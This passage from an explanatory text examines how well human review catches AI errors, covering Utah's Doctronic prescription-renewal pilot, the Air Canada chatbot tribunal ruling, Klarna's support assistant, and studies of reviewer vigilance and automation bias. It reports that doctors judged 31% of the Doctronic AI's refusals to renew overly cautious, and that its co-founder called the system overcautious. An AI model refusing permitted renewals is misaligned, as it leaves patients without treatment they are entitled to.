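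Human review shrinks in three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases.)

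Fierce Healthcare also gives results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. The doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious.

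The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91% of cases in which the first doctor agreed, and had objected at the same rate as the first doctors, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of the recommendations. Neither figure measures how often the AI was right, because doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

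This makes another of Utah's standards hard to interpret. A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement also uses the rate at which its system matches doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and its results would not have met Legion Health's standard. If two careful doctors agree on only about nine cases in ten, even a perfect system could not reach 98% unless someone first settled the cases on which the doctors differ.

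Agreement rates do not show how often rare harms occur. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. By the rule of three, if none of 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%. The 192 permitted drugs range from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner used for clots in the lung, and 1,250 patients spread evenly among them would mean six or seven per drug. The last phase will add evidence slowly. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors review a tenth of them, an error that affects one renewal in 1,000 will appear in the sample about once every ten months.

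So far the figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The trial also lacks a comparison group. Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight kinds of question might catch problems that doctors miss, but this can't be checked without a record of how ordinary renewals turn out. At three months, the state office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

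The Utah Medical Board (2026) called in April for the state to suspend the trial. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The dispute is about what counts as success, because a series of renewals could each follow the guidelines and still fail to keep the patient well. Reviewing each decision separately would not detect that. The agreement addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answered the worry about immediate harm, but doctors will stop reviewing every refill in the later phases.

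The agreement leaves patients free to sue the company if the AI harms them. The state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI made. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases. She regards most of the drugs as low risk but warns that one approved use of AI tends to lead quickly to others. Doctronic's co-founder has said that the system was overcautious and that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The company also hopes to add drugs. Either change would make the earlier results weaker evidence about the new system. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies were running trials in the state by October.

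### Answers that bind a company

Customer service has less supervision than law or medicine, because no employee reads most answers before the customer acts on them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

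Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and a chatbot in use in 2022 may not have been a language model. The ruling matters here because it made the company liable for an unchecked answer. The question was narrow and its correct answer was already in writing, so the company could have had the chatbot display the policy page instead of describing it. A company that has to honour its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to do so. But Moffatt had kept a screenshot and was willing to bring a case over a few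 hundred dollars, and most customers in that position would probably have given up.

Companies seldom include errors of this kind in the figures they publish about such systems. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and came back with the same problem 25% less often, and that the average request took under 2 minutes to resolve, down from 11. Klarna did not publish the share of answers that were wrong. In 2025 its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cutting costs, quality had suffered, and it was hiring people again.

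Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot would have looked like a success on most of these measures. It was short, it ended without a request for a human agent, and the customer got a clear answer. A company could apply a stricter test, closer to the one in τ-bench, by having staff check a random sample of conversations, including those in which the customer seemed happy, against the written policy.

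### Whether reviewers notice

In all these settings, people expect a human reviewer to catch the model's errors. Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

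If reviewers of AI output behave in the same way, they will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. If a model is wrong in half of 1,000 cases and reviewers miss 7% of its errors, 35 errors get through. If the model improves until it is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers now miss 30% of its errors, three get through. The system is then about 12 times as reliable, although the model makes only a fiftieth as many errors. If reviewers still caught 93% of errors, fewer than one would get through on average.

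Users' trust in the AI adds to the effect. In 2022 the researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AIs that differed in quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less effort on each application, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate final assessments than those with the worse AI.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but many experts still do. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% and 20% correctly. All of them were qualified to spot the mistakes, and many would presumably have done so without a suggestion. An engineer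 who counts such a reviewer as an independent check will overestimate the system's reliability, because the system's errors influence the reviewer's. Counting agreeing votes from models with shared errors leads to a similar overestimate, since those votes aren't independent either.

The order of work can reduce this influence. At Penda the clinician decided first and the model commented afterwards, so the clinician could not start from the model's judgement. A weakness of this arrangement is that people stop reading warnings if there are too many. Early versions of AI Consult gave red alerts for gaps in a patient's history that clinicians in a busy clinic could not realistically fill, and Penda had to loosen the threshold.

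A hospital can also measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays their staff watch. Suppose a hospital secretly alters 50 of the forms that a model has filled in, and its reviewers catch 40 of the 50, along with 80 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 80% of them, so the model made about 100 real errors and the reviewers missed about 20. Ordinary records of use would contain only the 80 they caught. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own, the estimated catch rate will be too high, so whoever plants them should copy mistakes the model has really made, such as recording last year's clot as a current one.
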